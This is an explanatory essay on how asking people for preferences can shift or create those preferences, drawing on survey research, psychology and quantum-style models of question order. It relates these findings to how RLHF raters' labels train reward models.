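# How eliciting and labeling preferences changes the preferences being measured

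## What it means for a question to change the preference it measures

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to state or reveal a preference, such as a survey question, a score out of ten, or a choice between two answers. Developers of AI chatbots depend heavily on it. They pay people to judge which of a model's outputs are better and train the model on those judgments, usually assuming that each judgment reflects values the person already had. Psychologists and survey researchers have long had reasons to doubt this assumption. A question can push an answer in one direction, lead someone to form a view on the spot where they had none, or change a view they already held. These effects are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences for a model that learns from the answers.

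### How one click reaches the model

In a labeling task, a rater (someone a developer pays or asks to judge model outputs) might see the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" and two answers from a chatbot. The balanced answer lists what people admire and condemn about the rapper and leaves the verdict to the reader. The direct answer says no and gives reasons. The rater clicks on the answer they think is better, and the recorded click is a label.

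Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such clicks to change the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks by having contractors compare one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a general-purpose language model at OpenAI, with about 40 contractors. They ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave thirty-six.

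A second model, the reward model, then learned from these comparisons to predict which output the raters would prefer. It gives each answer to a prompt a single score. In the last stage, the chatbot answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the chatbot to write higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier version. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. So a rater's click about Kanye can affect how the chatbot answers questions no rater saw, such as one about another celebrity or a politician.

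According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), RLHF remains the dominant way of fitting models to raters' preferences, though a related method, direct preference optimization, is becoming more common. That method skips the separate reward model but learns from the same kind of comparison, so the same questions about what a comparison records apply to it.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The standard link between clicks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give the balanced answer a score r₁ and the direct answer a score r₂. The chance that a rater picks the balanced one is then

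P(balanced over direct) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose r₁ is 1.1 and r₂ is 0. Since e^1.1 is about 3 and e^0 is 1, the chance that the first option is preferred is about 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. Adding five points to both scores would not change this chance, because it depends only on the difference between them, as *Lecture 2* of Lambert's RLHF course shows in deriving the formula. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

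Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the clicks and adjusting the reward model's scores to make those clicks as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.29 for a click on the balanced answer and 1.39 for a click on the direct answer. If three raters in four choose the balanced answer, the gap between the scores settles at 1.1. If a different page layout had reduced that share to 60%, the gap would have settled at 0.4, and no one could have told from the clicks alone that the layout was responsible.

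Many labeling interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly discard that strength before training and keep only which answer was preferred. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be good, since the rater could only compare it with the alternatives on the screen.

### What has to be true for the label to be an unbiased reading

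The formula assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the preferences people express are a noisy reflection of it. Lambert states this assumption in the textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) break it into separate claims, which are easy to state for the Kanye task.

For clicks to measure raters' existing preferences, each rater must have had at least a rough preference, before the page loaded, about how a chatbot should handle a question on a celebrity's character. The procedure must not have changed the choice, so the same rater would have chosen the same answer if the two answers had been swapped, the instructions had been different, or the page had included a button for "about equal". Any remaining errors must cancel out across raters, with mistakes toward the balanced answer as likely as mistakes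 toward the direct one.

In their training, Christiano and colleagues allowed for errors that cancel out. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people still make some mistakes even when one option is far better. Random answers at this rate turn a true share of 75% into 72.5%. The balanced answer still comes out ahead, and a developer who knows the error rate can correct for it. An error that always leans the same way gives no such assurance, because more raters only reproduce it more precisely. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so errors had little chance to cancel within a pair and had to cancel across different pairs, if at all.

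These conditions are probably close enough to true for a lot of labeling, such as when one answer gets the facts right and the other is gibberish. Ghafouri and colleagues concede this, but argue that many labels on value-laden questions are not preferences at all. Ouyang and colleagues described their training target as the preferences of a particular set of labelers, influenced by the instructions, by being paid, and by who gave the instructions. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as a kind of survey, which seems right. Survey designers assume that wording and layout affect answers until someone has checked.

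### A moved answer, a new preference, a changed person

Let V₀ be how much more the rater values the balanced answer than the direct one just before the task. Let A(m) be the preference they report under procedure m, which covers everything about how the question is asked, including the wording, order, buttons, instructions, and pay. Let V₁ be how much more they value the balanced answer afterwards, away from the task. If the measurement is clean, V₀ exists, A(m) differs from it only by error that favors neither answer, whatever m is, and V₁ equals V₀.

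In a **response shift**, the recorded answer A(m) changes with how the question is put, m, while the underlying preference stays the same (V₁ = V₀). Say the rater mildly prefers the direct answer but clicks on the balanced one because the instructions warn against taking sides on living people. They would still prefer the direct answer when using a chatbot at home that evening.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where what people value is unusually easy to separate from how they judge. In its driving game, each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns fifty. Two people can agree on all of those point values and still prefer different stretches of driving, because one adds up the points collected so far and the other considers whether the driver made the best decisions. A question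 that steers people toward one way of judging will change their answers without changing what they value. The researchers deliberately tried to do this to make the answers fit the preference model better.

A **constructed preference** is one the rater forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Here the rater had never thought about how chatbots should discuss celebrities, so there was no V₀ for the answer to depart from. They might click on the balanced answer if the word "fair" comes to mind while they read, or the direct one if they think of "evasive" instead. The click is still somewhat informative, since the rater may well care about both fairness and straight talk. But they had no settled ranking of the two before the question, so another wording could lead to a different answer. A click made without forming any view is even less informative, and survey researchers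 call it a non-attitude.

A **lasting change** is a difference in preference that remains after the elicitation ends and that a later, separate measure can find (V₁ differs from V₀). For example, a rater who prefers direct answers might work through several hundred comparisons under instructions that favor balance, and a month later, when nobody is paying them, like balanced answers better. Their first label may have been perfectly accurate, since a lasting change need not distort the label that a task collects. But it changes the person, and so affects every label they give afterwards. A lasting change can also begin as a constructed preference, when a view that someone improvised for the task stays with them.

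Measurement reactivity is the general name for a change that measuring causes in the thing measured. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, disputes what it describes as psychologists' usual assumption that interviews and questionnaires leave people unchanged. The idea appears in many disciplines under different names. The protocol for a British project on clinical trials, *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, lists "mere-measurement", "question-behaviour effect" and "self-generated validity". Philosophers of science have the parallel notion of a reflexive measurement, which *Reflexive Measurement* (2022) compares to the announcement of a bank run that causes the run.

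Usage varies on whether reactivity requires a change in the thing being measured. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) counts changes in the data people give about themselves as reactivity, along with changes in behavior and emotion. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the state itself from changes only in how people report it. A response shift is reactivity in the reporting sense, but not in the strict sense, which requires the preference itself to change.

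### Why an unstable answer proves little by itself

The Kanye request comes from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings. One person rated the same neutral chatbot answer to it twice, giving it 87 out of 100 one time and 54 the other. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the case, interpret it as a constructed preference. In their reading, the answer looks fair from one angle and evasive from another, and the rater probably considered it from a different angle each time. The request and the answer were identical both times, so a change of wording cannot explain the gap.

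That reading is plausible, but a difference of 33 points does not establish it. The rater may have skimmed the answer once and read it properly the other time. Their opinion may have changed for reasons unrelated to the rating task, such as a news story or a conversation with a friend. Or rating the answer the first time may have changed how they saw it the second time. All three could explain the instability, but only the last is reactivity, and supporting that explanation requires a comparison that separates it from the others.

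The easiest comparison is to ask the same person the same question again and see how often the answers match, which is called test-retest consistency. Opinions have little time to change within an hour, so disagreement over that gap suggests carelessness or a view made up afresh each time. Including some items with an obvious right answer helps distinguish the two, since a careless rater will miss them. Over longer gaps, opinions can really change. Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, defines reliability as the consistency of repeated measures net of true change, but separating true change from error with only two occasions requires further assumptions. A third occasion makes this more feasible. If only errors vary, answers two years apart should agree about as well as answers one year apart, whereas drifting opinions make agreement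 fall as the gap grows. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, thinks such drift is normal in labeling, both during the work and after it.

Repeating a question also fails to reveal a bias that stays the same each time. If the balanced answer always appears on the left and raters favor the left, they will choose it every time, and the labels will be consistent but wrong.

To detect an effect of the procedure, a researcher has to vary it. For example, they could randomly assign raters to see the balanced answer on the left or on the right, in the same week, and compare the share in each group who prefer it. Both groups would contain about as many careless people and would have read the same news, so a reliable difference must come from the order. That difference would show that A(m) depends on m, but not whether there was an underlying V₀, because a response shift and a constructed preference would both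 produce it. Distinguishing the two takes further evidence about the rater, such as whether their answers to related questions are consistent or predict which chatbot they choose to use. Stone and colleagues make a similar complaint about studies of mood and symptoms, most of which cannot distinguish a real change from a change in reporting because nobody has an objective measure of the state.

Measuring a lasting change requires a randomly chosen comparison group that skips the labeling. Comparing raters before and after labeling fails because the "before" measurement is itself an elicitation and may cause some of the change. The comparison group represents what the raters would have been like without labeling, since both groups live through the same weeks and answer the same separate question at the end. French and colleagues describe a fuller version, the Solomon four-group design, in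 which researchers randomize people to get a treatment or not and, independently, to take a first measurement or not.

Studies of labeling would also benefit from a group of people who read the chatbot's answers without judging them. Raters read a lot of model text, and it may persuade them whether or not they are asked to rate it.

Researchers often have no independent, fresh sample to compare with repeat respondents. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, an Austrian election survey, questioned some people up to 23 times without one, so the analysts related the quality of people's answers to the number of rounds they had completed. People who stay for 23 rounds may differ from newcomers in many ways. Labeling teams are shaped by hiring as well as by who stays. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. An experienced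 rater whose labels match the researchers' judgments may have learned to agree with them through the work, or may have been hired for already agreeing.

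## Theories of why asking can create or alter a preference

Psychologists, political scientists and economists have tried to explain why answers depend on how and when someone asks. They disagree about what a person has in mind before the question and how answering affects that person afterward. Almost any of their theories can explain a single odd answer, but their predictions differ when the same person answers the same question twice.

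### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence that people build preferences while answering comes from gambling. At the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered players pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average.

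*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) recounts an experiment in which players chose a safer bet and a long shot about equally often. When they then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal. If a single ranking lay behind both answers, people would ask more for the bet they would rather play.

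Carelessness is the obvious explanation for preference reversals, and Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested it on students in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In their first experiment, 42.5% of the responses combined choosing the safer bet with pricing the long shot higher, and only 3.1% went the other way. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safer bet with some probability p, and that choosing and pricing each have their own rate of random error. Solving the equations gave p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. At the nearest possible value, p = 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should have been equally common, which they were not.

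They argue that people approach the two tasks differently. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little, which is a form of anchoring. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point, so the odds count for more. One student told them that when he saw the long shot alone, "my assessment of what it was worth to me, you know, changed." A later experiment that Slovic describes replaced the cash prizes with things like movie passes and restaurant dinners, which don't translate directly into a price. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, so the match between cash prizes and cash prices seems to cause much of the effect, though not all of it.

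Repeating the same question does not expose a preference reversal. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safer bet over the long shot all three times. He had also priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His choices and his prices each ranked the bets consistently, but in opposite orders. When the experimenters challenged eleven students about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed one only after seeing how someone could exploit their answers to take their points, and two refused to change anything.

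Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that people have limited mental capacity, so they construct preferences using whatever shortcut suits the task. Slovic lists several shortcuts, such as starting from a number and adjusting it, ignoring whatever the options have in common, and going by the most important attribute. He applies the idea to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment, so people could still have settled tastes in other areas.

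The tendency to go by the most important attribute matters for labeling because some tasks ask raters to choose between two answers and others ask for a score. In one study in Slovic's review, 67% of people chose a road-safety program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen it. If raters think fairness matters most in an answer about Kanye, the balanced answer could similarly do better in a direct choice than in separate ratings. The two formats would then give a developer different rankings, and neither ranking would be more real than the other. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, accept this. They compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology and propose a "building code" for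 constructing them well.

### Answers as samples of what comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explain more exactly how people improvise an answer. They call any reason for favoring one side of an issue a consideration. They assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues and answer by averaging the ones that come to mind. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently.

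Suppose a rater holds ten considerations about how a chatbot should discuss Kanye, six favoring a balanced answer and four favoring a direct one. Three come to mind at random, and the rater chooses the answer that most of them favor. The balanced answer has a majority in 80 of the 120 possible sets of three, so the rater chooses it 67% of the time.

Now suppose the instructions warn against evasive answers, and the warning always brings one pro-B consideration to mind. The other two come from the remaining nine, of which six favor A. A now wins only if both favor it, which happens in 15 of 36 cases, or 42%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores goes from 0.69 in A's favor to 0.34 in B's. The reward model would learn the opposite ranking even though the person's ten considerations had not changed.

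If the rater answers the original question twice, with a fresh draw of considerations each time, the two answers match only 56% of the time. If one of the three considerations from the first time is still in mind the second time, the answers match 64% of the time, although the rater still chooses A 67% of the time overall. Asking again quickly can therefore make people look more consistent even though their views are no firmer. Thinking harder has a real effect, because a larger sample represents the whole set better. With nine considerations in mind, this rater would choose A every time.

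In this account, the six-to-four split is stable and could look like a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on a weak preference can be defensible when someone picks A over B in, say, 75% of contexts. But they worry that the same 75% can also come from someone with no view at all, or from wording that the model should not learn from.

Zaller and Feldman tested the theory by interviewing people twice, a month apart. In each interview, people answered three policy questions and described what had come to mind. One teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. People whose remarks all pointed the same way in both interviews repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the question. People whose remarks split evenly did so 50%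 to 59% of the time, which is close to chance, though these groups had only seven to eleven people each.

This fits the theory well, but the people in that comparison gave their reasons after answering and may have looked for reasons that suited the answer. Remarks made after answering correlated with the answers at 0.70 on average, compared with about 0.40 for remarks made beforehand. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of the gap to errors in coding the responses. A gap would also appear if giving an answer shapes the reasons people think of next.

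Evidence about who changes their answers is harder to explain away. In a study Zaller and Feldman cite, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they thought important, but did not shift other people's answers. Zaller later acknowledged that some attitudes are harder to shape than the model in his 1992 book allows.

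### Answers that leave a trace

Sampling leaves the stock of considerations as it was. Several older theories allow the answer itself to change what a person thinks.

According to self-perception theory, which psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s, people partly work out their attitudes by observing their own behavior, much as an outsider would. A rater who notices they keep choosing balanced answers may conclude that they like balance. This should happen mostly to people who had no clear view beforehand.

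Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict. A rater who picks the balanced answer gives up whatever was good about the direct one. They can ease the discomfort by deciding that the direct answer was worse than they had thought. The effect should be strongest after a close choice that the person made freely. On either theory, a rater who is asked the same question again should give the same answer and hold it more firmly.

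Pay could weaken both effects, since someone who acts for money need not explain the act by their attitudes or feel bad about it. But raters usually earn the same whichever answer they choose, so the money does little to explain why they picked the balanced one.

A third possibility is that asking changes a preference by changing what comes to mind, without any self-observation or discomfort. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson treat a preference as the result of searching memory. They argue that remembering one thing makes it easier to recall again and temporarily suppresses competing memories. In their example, someone who has just moved is trying to recall their new phone number, but a clerk reads out the old one to check it and the new one becomes impossible to retrieve. Similarly, a rater who starts by thinking of reasons for balance may find it harder to think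 of reasons for directness, so the order in which reasons are recalled matters even within a single judgment. Weber and Johnson suggest that sellers first recall what is good about a thing and buyers what is bad, which would help explain why sellers ask for more than buyers offer.

This kind of suppression usually fades quickly, so on its own it would produce only a temporary preference. Weber and Johnson argue that questions can also change memory permanently. They cite studies in which asking people about their intentions affected their behavior months later, even though they did not remember being asked. If so, a conscious wish to stay consistent cannot explain the effect. Experimenters have disputed for decades the separate question of whether ordinary choices change what people like.

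### Order-dependent probability models

Jerome Busemeyer, Zheng Wang, Emmanuel Pothos and others have built mathematical models based on the idea that answering a question changes the person who answers. They use the probability rules of quantum mechanics, which were designed for measurements that disturb what they measure. The rules are abstract, and applying them to opinions does not require the brain to work by quantum physics.

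*Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* illustrates the idea with two questions, whether Bill Clinton is honest and whether Al Gore is. An arrow of length one on a sheet of paper represents a person's state of mind. The Clinton question has a "yes" line and a "no" line at right angles to each other. The chance of a "yes" is the square of the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the "yes" line. Answering "yes" moves the arrow onto that line, so the person is certain to answer "yes" again if the question is repeated immediately.

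The Gore question has its own pair of lines, turned 30 degrees from Clinton's in this example. The arrow starts 45 degrees from Clinton's "yes" line and 15 degrees from Gore's. Clinton's chance of a "yes" is 50% if he comes first and 72% if he comes second, because answering about Gore moves the arrow. Gore's chance is 93% if he comes first and 50% if he comes second. If the person answers about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again, the two Clinton answers match only 62.5% of the time, because the first answer settles the person's opinion of Clinton and the Gore question makes it uncertain again.

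One quantity stays the same in both orders. Whichever question comes first, the chance that the second answer differs from it is the square of the sine of 30 degrees, or 25%. More elaborate versions of the model share this property, called the QQ (quantum question) equality:

P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

The equality is a demanding prediction because the model has no parameters that can be adjusted to fit the data. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Clinton honest when they were asked about him first, and 57% did when they were asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Yet the share of people who judged the two men differently was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other, according to Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. Wang and colleagues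 found in 2014 that the equality held closely across 72 datasets. Most were national surveys, which had 651 to 3,006 participants each according to *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016).

One exception is a poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, which clearly violated the QQ equality. Wang and Busemeyer attributed the violation to the background information that respondents got before each question. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the information could be treated as part of the question, in which case the equality should still hold. The simplest quantum models, in which each answer corresponds to a single line, must also satisfy a stricter set of equations. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015)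 gives an example of data that satisfy the QQ equality but not the stricter equations.

A bigger problem for the quantum interpretation is that a more ordinary process can also satisfy the equality. Kang proves this for a model in which some people repeat their first answer and the rest answer the second question as if it had come first. If 44% of the people in the Clinton and Gore poll were repeaters, Gore would get 60% in second place and Clinton 58%, almost exactly the poll's figures. The model does not describe people well, since it predicts that 28% would give different answers about the two men, when the poll found 22%. Wang and colleagues also found that order effects in the surveys do not grow with the gap between the two ratings, though they would if people were just repeating answers. But the model shows that data can satisfy the equality when nobody's opinion has changed, because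 repeating an answer to look consistent is a response shift.

The surveys could not have settled this, because each person answered each question only once. *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) reports an experiment designed to address this. For each of 12 pairs of issues, 325 people answered one question, then a related one, then the first again. To make the first answer harder to recall, the experiment used a scale from 0 to 100 and had people memorize numbers in between. For the average person, the change between the first and repeated answers had a standard deviation of about 10 points. These answers also agreed less for pairs whose two questions were less closely correlated, as the model predicts.

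This supports the model less than it seems to. If the question was vague, or people answered it carelessly, both correlations would be lower even if the question in between didn't disturb their answers. The experiment had no group that answered the same question twice in a row, because Busemeyer and Wang expected people to repeat their first answer from memory. The second time, the question also asked what people thought "at this moment", having just considered the other issue, which invites them to adjust their answer.

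Some people give the same answer when asked again, even after a related question. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* shows that the standard model cannot account for both this repetition and order effects. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, account for both by using a more general kind of quantum measurement, and *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) adds a memory for earlier answers. Both revisions make the theory more realistic but harder to refute by asking twice, because it now allows answers to either repeat or change.

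White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, come closer to isolating the effect of answering. They showed people one image and then another, and compared those who rated their feelings about the first with those who only looked at it. Rating the first image changed how people rated the second. Exposure alone cannot explain the difference, since both groups saw the same images, but it could still arise because people use a rating scale differently after using it once. The result also concerns only the next answer, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last a month.

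*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that order effects are evidence of how judgment works, not biases to correct. The surveys suggest that order effects follow a rule, but someone training a chatbot may still want to correct for them, because the order of the questions has no bearing on which answer is better.

### Practice as a way of discovering preferences

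The economist Charles Plott reached a more optimistic view after trying to get rid of preference reversals. In 1979 he and David Grether ran experiments to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, who might make participants behave oddly. Participants in the new experiments still reversed their preferences.

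Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but their first answers to an unfamiliar question reflect them badly. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, they find out what they want. If this is right, early answers are unstable because people lack experience, and later answers deserve more weight.

The evidence on reversals gives him some support. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But such penalties reward any consistent ranking, including one that people make up on the spot to stop losing money. A better test is to give people different starting points and see whether their preferences converge with practice. Weber and Johnson cite work in which the influence of an arbitrary starting number persisted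 despite experience and market feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice helps people discover preferences they already have.

Even if Plott is right about markets, labeling lacks most of what his hypothesis requires. A rater who picks the worse of two answers never has to rely on it, unlike a shopper who has to drink the coffee they bought. When raters do get feedback, it is often about whether they followed the instructions or agreed with a reviewer. Practice with this feedback could teach them what the developer prefers, and their choices would then look as settled as those of people who had discovered their own preferences.

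### What each account predicts about asking twice

| Account | Before the question | Same question again at once | Same question later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed preferences | Often no complete ranking | Same answer if the format is the same | Can reverse if the format changes, such as from choosing to pricing |
| Sampling of considerations | A mix of reasons for both sides | Matches more often than after a long gap, because recent reasons return | Varies around a stable share, which new cues can shift |
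| Self-perception | A weak or unclear view | Same answer, held more firmly | Drifts toward what the person remembers choosing |
| Dissonance reduction | Two options with real merits | Same answer, with a wider gap in liking after a close choice | The wider gap remains |
| Memory accessibility | Stored experiences and past reactions | Same answer, because its reasons are easy to recall | The effect fades, unless answering altered the memory itself |
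| Order-dependent probability (standard version) | A state with no definite answer | Same answer with certainty | Less certain if a related question came in between |
| Discovered preference | A stable ranking the person does not yet know well | May change as the person corrects a mistake | Settles with practice and feedback, on the same ranking from any starting point |

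## Surveys of people who had no opinion before they were asked

Most of the theories above assume that people have something to draw on when asked a question, even if only a few conflicting reasons. Survey researchers have argued for sixty years about how many answers are non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion at all.

### Three interviews in four years

The debate began with a panel study in which the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center asked the same sample of Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Smith (1981) reported in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, that the correlation between answers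 two years apart was usually 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not help predict them.

Converse had two reasons to doubt that people had simply changed their minds. The overall split of opinion hardly moved, so nearly equal numbers of people would have had to switch in each direction. Answers given four years apart also agreed about as well as answers given two years apart, which suggests error in the answers rather than gradual change in opinion.

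He proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and always give it, while everyone else answers at random each time. Suppose 30 people in 100 have fixed opinions and the other 70 answer by tossing a coin. In the second interview, the 30 repeat their answers, and about 35 of the other 70 repeat theirs by chance. In total, about 65 in 100 people, or 13 in 20, give the same answer both times.

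The model also implies that anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be answering at random, so their second answer should not help to predict their third. Those who did not switch are a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who happened to give the same random answer twice, so their answers should correlate better than the whole sample's, though not perfectly. Converse tested this on the question he expected to fit best, whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private business. Across the whole sample, the correlation between 1956 and 1958 answers was 0.24. For 1958 to 1960, the model predicted correlations of 0.00 among the switchers and 0.47 among the rest. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49.

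This is a remarkable fit, but it is for only one question, which Converse picked because it suited the model. The other questions fit less well, and he allowed for a small group whose opinions had really changed. Robert Erikson's 1979 reanalysis, which Smith cites, rejected the black-and-white model as a literal description.

Converse also saw that the same numbers could arise if the people he called random understood the question but were torn exactly 50–50. He thought this absurd, because the question would have to leave one group certain and each of the others perfectly balanced, with nobody leaning 70–30. In Zaller and Feldman's sampling account, by contrast, people normally lean toward one side.

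### Laws that do not exist

Asking people about fictitious laws comes much closer to proving that they had no prior opinion than showing that their answers change, since nobody can already have a view of a law that was never written. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing a fictitious "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, and Smith reports that 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26% to 31% offered opinions.

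Pollsters have repeated the Public Affairs Act question several times, with very different results. In 1995 the Washington Post told people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act, and 43% gave an opinion, according to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*. In 2013 YouGov asked Americans online and listed "unsure" as an answer. HuffPost's *Beware* reports that only 15% gave an opinion, with 9% for repeal and 6% against. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* describes a British YouGov poll in which 18% gave an opinion, evenly divided for and against repeal.

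The share varied across these surveys, so it is not a fixed fraction of the public who will answer anything. But the surveys differ in decade, country, wording and method, so they cannot show what made the share rise or fall.

### What the answers express

Many respondents seem to guess what a law is about from its name and then apply a general view. According to Smith, people favored the Monetary Control Act, one of the bills Schuman and Presser asked about, because they wanted to curb inflation and thought the act sounded like a program to do that, though it dealt with bank regulation.

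Such an answer is good evidence of what the person thinks about inflation but almost no evidence of what they think about bank regulation. It would correlate with their other economic views, and they would probably give it again a month later, so a test-retest check would not reveal that they had no opinion on bank regulation. Smith points out that this conflicts with Converse's model, in which people without an opinion answer at random.

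When a survey question names a politician, people can base their answer on how they feel about that politician. YouGov told one sample that President Obama wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, against 3% of Democrats. It told another sample that Republicans in Congress wanted repeal, and 28% of Democrats disagreed, against 4% of Republicans. These people had a strong attitude toward the president or the party rather than the Act.

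Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, likewise conclude from a British survey that people look for the likely meaning of the question rather than answer at random. Respondents who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a nonexistent issue, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to. The link with interest was stronger when the survey asked about interest first. Perhaps people who have just said they follow politics find it awkward to admit they have never heard of an issue, in which case the survey helped produce the opinions it recorded.

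Other people answer to oblige the interviewer. Converse recalled respondents who made it fairly clear that their answer meant little and that they were being polite or trying not to look ignorant. Such answers don't reflect opinions on the issue, but they may still lean one way if people who choose blindly tend to agree or to pick the safer option. Smith found little sign of another explanation, that people had mixed up the fictitious law with a real one.

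Guesses based on the name do more harm to a model trained on these answers than unbiased random choices do, because they attach a value the respondent really holds to the wrong object and do not cancel out.

People who don't know the facts about an issue may still have an opinion on it. In a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96% had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, although a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was. Smith also gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing what it is, because they object to minimum wages in principle.

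### Offering a way out

If people invent opinions because the question seems to demand one, fewer should do so when they are given permission not to answer. Bishop and his colleagues tested this by adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue". HuffPost reports that in one experiment, the share of people who gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act fell from 24% to 4%.

The effect also appears with real topics, where many people who don't volunteer that they have no opinion will say so if that is one of the listed answers. In a 1978 experiment in the General Social Survey, a large American survey, people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the interviewer didn't mention "don't know" as an option, 4.7% gave that answer, compared with 22.4% when it was offered. Schuman and Presser typically found that offering the option increased the share of such answers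 by 20 to 25 percentage points.

Some people who have no opinion still give one when they are invited to say they have none. The interviewers in Converse's panel told people that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion on everything, and in 1960 they asked whether each person had an opinion on an issue before asking what it was. The answers that Converse judged to be random came from people who chose to answer anyway.

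A "don't know" option also attracts people who have views. Smith describes a national survey on wind energy in which interviewers recorded the reason for each "don't know". About 45% of these respondents were torn between the options rather than lacking an opinion. In the election surveys, 34% of the people who took no side in 1956 and 41% in 1960 chose "not sure, it depends". Smith suggests that others may say "don't know" because they are shy, want privacy or hope to finish sooner.

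In the notation used earlier, a rater who is torn between two answers has a V₀ close to zero, and a rater with no view has no V₀. If both have to choose, each may pick the balanced answer half the time. But only the first rater has given a developer useful information, namely that the two answers are about equally good.

### Vague questions or missing opinions

The main reply to Converse is that vague questions produced the inconsistent answers. Someone who firmly believes that the government should run power stations but stay out of housing has no good way to answer a question that combines the two, and might agree one year and disagree the next without changing their mind about either. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated the effect of such vagueness and concluded that it explained nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data.

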